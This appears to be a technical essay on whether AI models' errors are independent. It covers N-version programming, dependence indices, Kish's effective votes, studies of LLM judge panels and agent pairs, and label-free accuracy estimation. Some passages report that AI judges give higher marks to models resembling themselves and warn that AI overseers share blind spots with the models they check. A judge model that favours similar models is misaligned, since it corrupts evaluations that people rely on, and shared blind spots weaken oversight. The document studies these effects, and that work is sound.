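By 1986, engineers had proposed N-version programming for nuclear reactors and used paired programs in the wing controls of an Airbus. The argument for this approach assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson designed an experiment to test that assumption, published that year as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Two earlier experiments couldn't test it because they counted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed.

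Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any reference books but were told not to discuss the project with one another. To be accepted, a program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different 200 so that a single test set wouldn't weed out the faults they shared.

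Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million cases in an earlier study. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the 28th program's.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of cases. In all, 23 were right on more than 99.9%. If programs this reliable failed independently, it would be practically impossible for many of them to fail on the same case, yet on some cases eight of them did. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a partial replication by Hatton on a different problem also found that failures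 weren't independent.

The experiment measured how often programs failed on the same case, even if they got different values wrong. A majority could therefore have agreed on a wrong launch decision much less often than programs failed together.

The joint failures alone also don't show whether some inputs were hard for everyone or some programmers shared a misconception. Knight and Leveson suspected that difficulty played a part, and when they asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. An ambiguous specification, another common source of shared faults, is a less likely explanation here because the researchers had rewritten the specification after the earlier study exposed its ambiguities.

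### Correcting for difficulty

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, try to separate shared difficulty from other causes of joint error. For each pair of models, they estimate the difficulty d of an item as the share of the remaining models that got it wrong. They leave the pair out because its own joint errors would otherwise make an item look harder and so partly explain themselves away. They then estimate each model's error rate at each level of difficulty, by logistic regression, and multiply the two rates to get the expected rate of joint error. Their behavioural entanglement index is

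BEI = average over items of (1 − d)^w × [J − pA(d)·pB(d)],

where J is 1 if both models are wrong on the item and 0 otherwise, and w sets how much extra weight easy items get.

On the 800 easy invoices, A and B each err 2.5% of the time, so we would expect 0.5 joint errors, but there are 8. On the 200 hard ones, they each err 40% of the time, so we would expect 32, but there are 52. The total is 27.5 more joint errors than expected. Without correcting for difficulty, the excess was 50, so difficulty accounts for 22.5 of it. Dividing 27.5 by the 1,000 invoices gives a BEI of 0.0275 for w = 0. With w = 1, the hard invoices count half as much, since their d is 0.5, and BEI falls to 0.0175.

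Kuai and colleagues favour easy items because a joint error on an item that other models get right is a better sign of a shared blind spot. On a hard item, one model may succeed where the other fails because it is more capable. BEI is an excess rate, not a correlation, so whether a value is large depends on how often the models err.

A second index, cumulative information gain (CIG), similarly corrects for tempting wrong answers. It estimates how popular each wrong option is from the other models' errors, adding one to each count so that no option has zero probability. On each hard invoice, the counts of 5, 0 and 0 become popularities of 6/8, 1/8 and 1/8. Two models choosing independently in these proportions would match with probability 0.59, the sum of the squares. On the easy invoices, where no other model erred, the probability is 1/3.

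We should therefore expect about 33.5 matches among the 60 shared errors, not the 20 that random choice would give. A and B match on 42, so one commonly chosen wrong account explains most of the excess over 20. CIG multiplies each item's surplus or shortfall by −log c, where c is the expected probability of a match, so that unlikely matches count for more. It then averages over all items, including those without a shared error. For the invoices, the result is about 0.006.

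Kuai and colleagues test whether an index is larger than chance would produce by simulating results many times from the estimated rates, with the two models independent at each level of difficulty. They then count how often the simulated index is at least as large as the real one. For CIG, they simulate matches with the expected probabilities. They also adjust for the number of pairs they test, since with many pairs, some will look unusual by luck.

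### Should difficulty be taken out?

A company that relies on B to catch A's mistakes has 60 uncaught errors, and it doesn't matter to the company that some were on hard invoices. To predict joint failures on this mix of invoices, it should therefore use the uncorrected phi of 0.56, but that figure depends on the mix. Phi is only 0.38 among the easy invoices and 0.42 among the hard ones, because combining the two groups adds the effect of their different error rates. If next month's invoices are all easy, the company should expect a phi of 0.38.

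The corrected index is more useful for checking whether two models share something beyond the items they were given. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, make a related case for comparing models at matched levels of difficulty. They graded distorted images by how much the distortion lowered human accuracy, then measured how closely the errors of various image models resembled those of people. Which of two common architectures was closer to people depended on the grade, and an average over all the images would have hidden this reversal. The paper's abstract and introduction disagree about which architecture was closer on the milder distortions.

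However, the correction depends on a good estimate of difficulty, and a small pool of models gives a poor one. Suppose that, in the test with error rates of 2% and 40%, all the models err independently within each half. With only two other models to estimate difficulty from, many hard items look easy because both models happened to get them right. Even with perfect estimates of the error rates at each value of d, the correction removes only about 40% of the spurious covariance. With sixteen others, as in Kuai and colleagues' study of 18 models, it removes about 97%.

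A large pool can cause the opposite problem. If all the models learned the same mistaken rule from the same web pages, the other models will fail the same items as the pair. Those items will then look hard, and correcting for difficulty will remove part of the dependence that an auditor wants to find. Grading difficulty by human performance avoids this. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which human annotators disagreed to a similar degree, and the average phi between judges fell from 0.39 to 0.06. However, human grading doesn't correct for difficulty that only models face. It makes sense to report the uncorrected figure along with any corrected one, and to say whose errors defined difficulty.

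### Phi and overlap depend on the error rates

Phi also depends on how often the models err. If the odds ratio between A's and B's errors stayed at 32 but each model was wrong on only 1% of invoices, phi would be 0.20 instead of 0.56. Improving both models can therefore lower phi even when the odds ratio is unchanged.

Unequal error rates also mean that the model that errs more often must make some errors alone. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) found that this can reverse a ranking. Pairs of AI agents did retail and financial tasks in which one agent passed its work to the other, and ordinary program code checked whether each had broken its instructions. The first agent was always a Mistral model, and the second was either a smaller Mistral model or a Google model. Each pair did 6,000 tasks. Overlap here is the number of joint failures divided by the number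 of tasks on which at least one agent failed.

| | Both from Mistral | Mistral and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 2,289 | 1,987 |
| Only the first fails | 66 | 289 |
| Only the second fails | 757 | 225 |
| Neither fails | 2,888 | 3,499 |
| Phi | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Overlap | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Log odds ratio | 4.88 | 4.67 |

Phi and overlap rose after the switch to another company's model, which suggests that failures became more correlated. The log odds ratio fell slightly, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The smaller Mistral model failed on 51% of its tasks and its partner on 39%, and the 757 failures that its partner didn't share lower both phi and overlap. At those failure rates, phi can't exceed 0.79 even if the smaller model shares every one of its partner's failures, so the observed 0.75 is close to the limit. The limit for the other pair is 0.98.

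The odds ratio isn't always a good replacement. It stays the same if we multiply a whole row or column of the error table by a constant, but a model's error rate can change in other ways. When Bhardwaj and colleagues used a much stronger first agent, which failed on fewer than 2% of tasks, the log odds ratio rose to 7.3 while overlap fell to 0.29. They warn against comparing 7.3 with the values in the table, partly because the first agent never failed alone, so the estimate depended on adding one half to an empty cell.

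They also report overlap because it shows directly how many failures a second agent would miss. Kohli prefers phi for panels of judges because calculating what extra votes add requires an ordinary correlation.

### The effective number of votes

That calculation comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Suppose k sources have error records with the same variance v, and the average phi over all pairs is r. The variance of the average of k records is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

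[k·v + k(k − 1)·r·v] / k² = v·[1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

The average of n independent records has variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

n equals k when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. For any positive r, n approaches 1/r as k grows, so adding sources with the same average correlation can't raise n above that limit. Kohli's nine judges had an average phi of 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes and a limit of about 2.6. For models as correlated as A and B, the limit is 1.8.

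The formula applies to an average in which every source counts equally, and a single value of r can hide clusters. For example, suppose that five of nine sources are identical and the other four are independent of them and of each other. Ten of the 36 pairs then have a phi of 1 and the rest have 0, so r is 0.28 and the formula gives 2.8 effective votes. But dropping four of the identical sources would leave five independent votes. Kohli checked for unequal correlations by dividing nine by the largest eigenvalue of the table of pairwise phis, which measures how much of the variation lies along a single shared direction. This gave 2.16, close to the 2.18 from Kish's formula. In the example with five identical sources, it would give 1.8, compared with 2.8 from the formula.

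### Pairs don't determine the whole pool

An effective number of votes also says nothing about how often all the sources fail at once. Suppose three sources are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, and every pair is wrong together on exactly 10, as independence predicts. All three phis are 0 and the effective number of votes is 3. These facts still allow several patterns of error:

| All three wrong | Exactly two wrong | Exactly one wrong | None wrong | Majority wrong |
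|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 240 | 730 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 27 | 243 | 729 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0 | 270 | 720 | 1.0% |

In the first row, the three pairs share errors on 30 different items, so the sources are never all wrong together. In the middle row, the sources are fully independent, and all three are wrong on 0.1% of items. In the last row, the three pairs share errors on the same 10 items, so all three sources are wrong on those items. The rate of unanimous error can therefore range from zero to ten times the rate expected under independence, even when each source's error rate and each pair's phi stay the same.

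The pool in the last row makes the most unanimous errors, but its majority vote is also the most accurate. A company that acts on the majority vote would want that pool, while one that trusts unanimous answers and sends every disagreement to a person would want the pool in the first row.

The range can also be wide when errors are correlated. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, three agents each succeed 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time, so all three could succeed together anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5% of the time. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together, since the chance of a common error probably varies from one input to the next. Fully describing how nine sources err together takes 511 numbers, because there are 512 possible patterns of right and wrong and their rates must add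 up to 100%. The nine error rates and 36 pairwise rates of joint error supply only 45 of these.

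## What have tests with known answers found about current models?

Researchers scoring language models against answer keys have found that the models' errors coincide far more often than they would if they were independent, even when the models come from different companies. They have had less success explaining why, and flaws in the tests can produce some of the same patterns.

### The same wrong option

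The largest study, by Kim and colleagues, used answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. Hugging Face's leaderboard had tested 349 models on 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had tested 71 models on 14,042. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict.

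Random choice is a weak baseline, because even models with nothing in common can pick the same wrong option if it is plausible enough. Old public questions may also have been in the models' training data. If two models have memorised the same half of a test, and each is independently wrong on 40% of the rest, phi over the whole test is 0.25. It would be 0 on a company's own documents, which neither model has seen.

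*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* largely avoids this problem because students and lawyers wrote its questions for the study, most of them since late 2025. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 305 multiple-choice questions. They all got the same 95 questions right and the same 5 wrong, and had mixed results on the other 205. The paper's figure of 87% for identical wrong answers appears to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, so it isn't comparable with the 60% on HELM. By that measure, a question that only one model failed counts as 100%, and two failing models choosing at random would average 67%.

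Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. The models may have correctly agreed that some of these applicants were unsuitable, but an applicant whom one model underrates has fewer second chances than the number of firms suggests.

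### Nine judges and two votes

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI they chose the better of two explanations, and in RewardBench the better of two chatbot replies. Each test had 1,000 items.

| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
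|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from simulations in which each judge kept its own pattern of mistakes but made them independently of the others. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, compared with fewer than one in the simulation. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

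Some of these shared errors may be differences of convention, with the judges applying a looser standard of contradiction than the annotators did. About half of the mistakes on items that all nine judges got wrong came from overusing the label "contradiction", which is the right answer for only 16.5% of items. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, so ambiguous items can't fully explain the shared errors.

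Kohli did the same calculation for people by drawing ten labels per item from the human annotations. The ten labels were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. By Kish's formula, these figures imply average correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between human labels, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 between the models.

The comparison favours people, however, because the answer key was the majority view of the same annotators. A mistake that most of them made therefore counted as correct, and any model that avoided it lost a point. A fairer test would score people and models against a key that neither group had produced.

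Kohli and the Colombian study both stress that the majority vote did little or no better than the best single model. This is a demanding standard, because finding the best model requires an answer key. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, and the vote scored 4.5 points higher. On the Colombian questions, the models averaged 74.6%, and the vote scored 84.3%, higher than 11 of the 15 models. Correlated errors removed much, but not all, of the benefit of voting in these tests.

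### Does buying from another company help?

There is only weak evidence that shared errors come mainly from a shared developer, so a buyer may not avoid many of them by using several companies. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company gave identical wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. On Hugging Face, the difference was 6.6 points for a shared company and 7.6 for a shared architecture.

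In Kohli's panel, the average phi correlation was 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three highest correlations were all between models from different companies, including 0.60 for Claude and Gemini. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's effective number of votes to 1.93.

These comparisons use models that already differ in many ways. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who are independent researchers, instead varied the second model deliberately and registered their predictions in advance. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed. Besides the two groups of 6,000 retail and financial tasks described above, they ran a third in which both agents used the same Mistral model. Those agents failed together on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Both agents failed in 90% of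 the tasks where at least one did.

Using a different model for the second agent lowered the log odds ratio from 6.66 to 4.88 with the smaller Mistral model and 4.67 with the Google model. The authors had predicted that a model from a different company would reduce the correlation more than a different model from the same company, but the data didn't support this.

Changing models had a modest practical benefit. With the Google model, the two agents still failed together on 33.1% of tasks. But the second agent worked from the first agent's output, so one bad output could cause both failures. In a smaller, secondary experiment where the agents worked separately, two copies of the same model both failed on 83% of the tasks that at least one of them failed, compared with about 62% to 64% for mixed pairs. This suggests that the hand-off hid part of the benefit of using different models.

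Two of the agents in the secondary experiment used the same Mistral model throughout, and the correlation between them didn't change noticeably when the third agent's model changed, so a general change in the tasks or the service is unlikely to explain the result. However, the experiment included only one substitute from each company, and the smaller Mistral model was also weaker, so the results can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a less capable one. The authors also decided to emphasise the log odds ratio after seeing the data, although the measure they had registered also showed the highest correlation for two copies of one model.

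### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even after controlling for developer and, where known, architecture. On HELM, if two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their rate of identical wrong answers was 13.5 points higher than for two average models, about six times the effect of sharing a developer. On Hugging Face, the increase was 5 points. Goel and colleagues found the same trend using CAPA and warn that AI overseers will share more blind spots with the models they check as both become more capable.

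After correcting for difficulty, Kuai and colleagues found statistically significant links among 18 models from six families, including between the newer models GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also found a link between two older models, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. They suggest that models of the same generation may share training signals or methods, but their data can't identify the cause.

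The Colombian study also grouped its strongest models together, but it used overall agreement, which is high for any accurate models.

Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem because they alone can make error sharing appear to rise with capability. When two models answer a question correctly but the key is wrong, the scorer records both as making the same error. Better models make fewer real errors, so these false ones make up a larger share of their total.

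Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the key is wrong on 50 of them. Two models err independently and choose evenly among the wrong options. Their real errors have nothing in common, but the scores show something else:

| Real error rate of each model | Questions scored as wrong for both | Same answer when both are scored wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 190 | 37% | 0.03 |
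| 20% | 82 | 55% | 0.13 |
| 10% | 56 | 78% | 0.28 |

With a perfect answer key, every row would show 33% in the third column and 0 in the last. A 5% error rate in the key is therefore enough to make independent models' errors look more alike as the models improve.

Answer keys could plausibly contain this many errors. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, the models unanimously contradicted the answer key on 134 questions, or 8.9% of MMStar. The rate was 14.4% for questions about fine visual detail and below 7% for mathematics and reasoning. The overall rate is similar to the rate of labelling errors that an independent study found using fresh human labels. However, some of these conflicts may be mistakes that the models share.

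Expert review doesn't remove every bad question. One option in the Colombian test read "thirty percent (10%)". Of the ten questions that the fewest models got right, two depended on a document that the models didn't have and another on a court ruling issued after their training. Scoring bugs can also hide shared errors. An early version of the MMStar audit's program sometimes replaced a model's answer with the answer in the key, and fixing this raised the number of unanimous conflicts elevenfold.

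The résumé ratings are also inconclusive. Kim and colleagues defined a model's error as its rating minus a human rating, and used the same human rating for every model. Any quirk in that human rating therefore enters every model's error, and makes up a larger share of the error when the model is accurate. This could explain part of both the high correlation of about 0.65 and its rise with accuracy.

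There is also reason to expect a real trend, because weak models may guess on many questions and scatter their errors, while strong models may fail mainly on questions with one very tempting wrong answer. Repeating the analysis on questions whose answer keys experts have rechecked would show how much of the trend remains. Until then, I'd treat its direction as plausible but its size as uncertain.

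### Judges pass the errors they share

Correlated errors affect any test in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and marked other models' answers right when they matched the judge's. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because wrong answers they shared counted as right. They underrated more accurate models, because right answers counted as wrong on questions the judge had got wrong.

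Goel and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of judge. They put 8,707 questions to 39 models, once with answer options and once without. The multiple-choice questions had an answer key, so they used those responses to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers without seeing a solution.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because capable judges resemble capable models, which deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller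 Qwen model 41%.

Kuai and colleagues tested whether errors on one set of questions could predict this favouritism on another. They measured the dependence between models on biology and psychology questions, then had three judges mark answers about law and business. A judge's approval tended to be less reliable when the answer came from a model whose errors resembled the judge's own, with rank correlations of 0.51 for BEI and 0.52 for CIG. On mathematics problems the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46. The ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong records barely predicted the favouritism.

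This result is less secure than the one from Goel and colleagues. A judge's approvals would be less reliable for a weak model anyway, because more of that model's answers are wrong, and the reported correlations don't adjust for this. The BEI result also depends on the extra weight BEI gives to easy items. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.29 for law and business and 0.03 for mathematics.

### Can better voting recover the loss?

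If correlated errors make a majority vote less accurate, a natural remedy is to give less weight to judges that repeat one another. Kohli tested three alternatives to a simple majority and measured how much each closed the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent.

- The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. It closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%.
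- Weighting judges by their accuracy, which requires an answer key, added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other tests.
- Choosing weights from the correlations between judges' errors also requires a key. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

Kohli's headline claim that established methods close at most 11% of the gap leaves out the last method because its results were unstable.

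Kuai and colleagues report a larger gain, but nearly all of it came from weighting judges by accuracy. They weighted three judges (GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model) by each one's accuracy, its dependence on the other judges and its dependence on the model it was marking. On 500 questions not used to set the weights, accuracy rose from 84.7% with a simple majority to 88.2%. Weighting by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so information about shared errors added 0.1 points.

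The two studies therefore agree that knowing the correlations had small or unreliable value. They differ on the value of knowing the accuracies, probably because their panels and weights differed. The nine judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so weights based on them were nearly equal. The panel of three mixed strong and weak models, and its weighting formula could exaggerate differences in accuracy. With three judges, a judge with more than half the weight decides every case alone.

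There is also a mathematical reason why correlations may not help. If all the judges are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, equal weights are already the best choice, however high the correlation. Adjusting the weights helps when some judges are near-copies and others are not, as in the earlier example of five identical sources and four independent ones. The effective number of votes describes an average with equal weights, and other weights can sometimes do better, so Kohli goes too far in arguing that no weighting scheme could extract a third independent vote from the panel.

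Methods that model the correlations more fully might also do better. Kohli cites one, CARE, whose developers report that it reduces aggregation error by up to 25%. Kohli expects CARE to face the same limit but didn't test it on the nine judges.

### Where agreement was a useful signal

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* examined when agreement predicts correctness, focusing mainly on agreement between repeated answers from one model. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course asked models from the GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times, collecting 265,000 answers. Some questions came from GPQA, where each question has four options, and others from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

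Answers were more likely to be right when agreement was higher, for every combination of model, prompt and test. The rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering. For all six combinations of model and prompt, the correlation was higher on AIME than on GPQA. In one comparison with GPT-4.1 mini, it was 0.59 on AIME and 0.30 on GPQA. AIME's larger number of possible wrong answers may explain this, though the two tests also differ in subject and difficulty.

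Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step also helped. Among GPQA questions on which at least 80% of its answers agreed, it got 28% wrong with this prompt and 39% without it. The prompt mostly made the model more accurate, and its effect on how well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones was less certain.

Agreement was least useful for GPT-4.1, the largest of the models. It reached 80% agreement on 77% of the GPQA questions, but its majority answer was right only 48% of the time, slightly less often than the smaller model's. When a model nearly always agrees with itself, agreement doesn't help much in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The exact model versions weren't recorded, but a smaller repeat with fixed versions found the same overconfidence.

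Part of the agreement on GPQA was unrelated to the content of the questions. Shuffling the options showed that the models favoured certain positions, and a shared preference could make different models choose the same wrong option. Kohli found that all nine judges on RewardBench tended to prefer the first reply, despite instructions in the prompt not to. Errors were also strongly correlated on the other three tests, which did not present a first and second reply.

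### Newer models and weaker correlations

Many of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. The Colombian study and Kuai and colleagues include more recent ones. So does a smaller set of tasks from Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which Grok 4.5 worked first and passed its output to the Mistral model. Both agents failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. Since the second agent depended on the first one's output, the excess may be due more to the hand-off than to the models. Still, the agents failed together on only 1.7% of tasks, compared with 33.1% for the Mistral and Google pair. Better models can therefore make shared failures rarer without making the remaining failures independent.

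None of these studies found a mixed pool of language models whose errors were close to independent. The least correlated pair among Kohli's judges had a phi of 0.16. The most favourable result is probably from *LLMs as a Jury*, where four models gave the same wrong answer on only 0.4% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. All four were right on about 84.6% of the problems, so none of them can have been wrong on more than about 15.4%. Even at that error rate, four models with independent errors would all be wrong on less than 0.06% of the problems. The observed rate is at least seven times higher, but it comes from only two problems, which is too few to estimate how strongly the models' errors were correlated.

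## What can be estimated when no right answers are known?

Several methods estimate error rates from outputs alone, and they can be accurate when their assumptions hold. Most of them assume that the sources err independently given the right answer, so they largely assume how correlated the errors are instead of estimating it from the data. A pool of sources that violates this assumption can produce exactly the same outputs as one that satisfies it.

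### Three sources and three agreement rates

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no items, and "yes" is right for half of them. Model i has the same error rate, eᵢ, on both kinds of item, and the models err independently. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

aᵢⱼ = (1 − eᵢ)(1 − eⱼ) + eᵢeⱼ.

Let rᵢ = 1 − 2eᵢ, which is 1 for a model that is always right and 0 for one that guesses. The equation then becomes 2aᵢⱼ − 1 = rᵢrⱼ. Three models give three such products, enough to solve for each model separately:

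r₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

If every pair agrees on 82% of items, each product is 0.64, so each r is 0.8 and each model has an error rate of 10%. The models don't have to be equally accurate. Agreement rates of 86%, 77% and 74% give error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. We have to assume that the models do better than chance, because the square root could also be negative, which would mean each model in the 82% example is wrong 90% of the time.

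### The same votes from a common belief

Now suppose that all three models follow a shared belief about each item, perhaps because they learned it from the same web pages, except that each model departs from it on 10% of items, independently of the others. The belief is wrong on 20% of items, equally often for both answers. Two models agree when both follow the belief or both depart from it, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. The calculation again returns an error rate of 10%.

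The true error rate is 26%, because each model follows a wrong belief on 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of items and departs from a correct one on 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. Two models are both wrong on 17% of items, compared with 6.8% if their errors were independent.

| | Independent errors | Common belief |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in each pair | 82% | 82% |
| All three agree | 73% | 73% |
| Error rate from the calculation | 10% | 10% |
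| True error rate | 10% | 26% |
| Phi | 0 | 0.53 |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 99.9% | 79.9% |

The 10% measures how often each model departs from the belief. The models are independent given the belief, and the calculation treats the belief as the right answer. Chang and Zhang, whose theorem explains why outputs can't distinguish the two columns, point out that other label-free methods have the same limitation.

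Adding models doesn't help if they follow the same belief. Ten models can produce 1,024 patterns of votes, and each is as common in one column as in the other, so every set of three still gives 10%. A goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether a statistical model's predicted frequencies match the observed ones, will show that independence fits as well as possible. As the pool grows, its majority vote approaches the belief, so its accuracy approaches 80% while the calculation predicts nearly 100%.

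### Does the calculation need equal errors on both labels?

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) used the same three agreement rates and defined two models as independent if both are wrong at the rate eᵢeⱼ, the product of their individual error rates. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) calls their solution incorrect, because models can err independently within each label and still break this product rule.

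The algebra supports the objection. Let π be the share of items for which "yes" is right, and suppose model i has an error rate of uᵢ on those items and vᵢ on the rest. If the models err independently within each label, then

(rate at which both are wrong) − eᵢeⱼ = π(1 − π)(uᵢ − vᵢ)(uⱼ − vⱼ).

When both labels occur, this is zero only if at least one of the two models has the same error rate on both. Suppose half the items are "yes" and half are "no", and three models each miss 20% of the "yes" items and none of the "no" items. Each model is then wrong on 10% overall. Any two of them are both wrong on 2% of items, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. They agree on 84%, and the calculation gives an error rate of 8.8% instead of 10%.

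But the two papers define independence differently, and the solution is correct if errors are independent over the whole set of items, because the product rule then holds by definition. Corrada-Emmanuel also objects that the solution contains a square root, which would usually be irrational, while error rates on a finite test are always fractions. But under the product rule, the number under the root is (r₁r₂r₃)², so the root is a fraction.

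We need the frequencies of all eight vote patterns from three sources to allow different error rates on the two labels. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the sources' errors are independent within each label, these frequencies leave only two solutions, the true one and one with the two labels swapped.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, gives a formula for π. Let Cᵢⱼ be the covariance between the "yes" votes of two models. Let T be the average, over items, of the product of all three models' deviations from their usual rates of voting "yes". Then

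π = ½ [1 − T / √(4C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃ + T²)].

Let δᵢ be how much more often model i says "yes" when "yes" is right than when "no" is right. Under independence, Cᵢⱼ = π(1 − π)δᵢδⱼ and T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)δ₁δ₂δ₃. The formula works because the δs cancel, leaving only π. Once we know π, we can solve for the error rates.

The seven unknowns are π and two error rates for each model. The eight frequencies add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. Whenever a sensible solution exists, it fits the data exactly, leaving no spare data to test the assumption.

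This approach can work well for sources deliberately made independent. Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, trained small neural networks on separate parts of US census data, giving each network different facts about people, and reports an error correlation of about 0.02. Three of the networks classified 20,000 records by whether the person had a job. The rarer label was correct for 10.0% of the records. The method estimated 8.9%, while counting majority votes gave 17.9%. When all three networks chose the rarer label, they were wrong 25% of the time, and the method estimated 30%. But finding this arrangement took a search through about 100 ways of dividing up the facts, which a customer who buys finished language models can't do.

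Small correlations also matter more when the sources are weak. Corrada-Emmanuel found that the estimates have "blind spots", near which a slight correlation causes a large error. The three-source calculation has the same problem. If a little dependence raises agreement by two percentage points, the estimated error rate is 8.8% when the true rate is 10%, and 35.9% when the true rate is 40%.

### Dawid and Skene's method

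The best-known label-free method comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They wanted to estimate how often doctors make mistakes when several assess the same patients and nobody knows the right assessment. Their method handles any number of sources and answer options. For each source, it estimates a table showing how often the source chooses each answer when a particular answer is right. It assumes that the sources err independently given the right answer.

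The method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the sources:

1. Start with a guess at the right answer to each item, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as the answer key. Estimate how common each right answer is, and fill in each source's table.
3. Use Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each item. For a given answer, multiply its overall frequency by the probability that each source would have voted as it did if that answer were right. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
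4. Return to step 2, counting each item in proportion to these probabilities, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

In the pool with the common belief, each model disagrees with the majority on 9% of items, so the first estimate of its error rate is 9%. By Bayes' rule, a two-to-one majority then has a 91% chance of being right and a unanimous answer a 99.9% chance. Recounting each model's errors with these probabilities raises the estimated error rate to 9.9%, and further rounds bring it to 10%. The calculation is identical for the independent models, because their votes are the same.

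*When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) derives the same kind of procedure for STAPLE, which combines the outlines that several doctors draw on a medical scan. No round can make the observed data less likely under the model, but the procedure may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones and not necessarily the best overall. Users therefore run it from several starting points.

Dawid and Skene's method can't detect dependence among sources on items with the same true label, because it assumes there is none. The only error correlation it can imply is the kind in the Platanios example, where one label is harder than the other for both models.

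### Two sources and two groups of items

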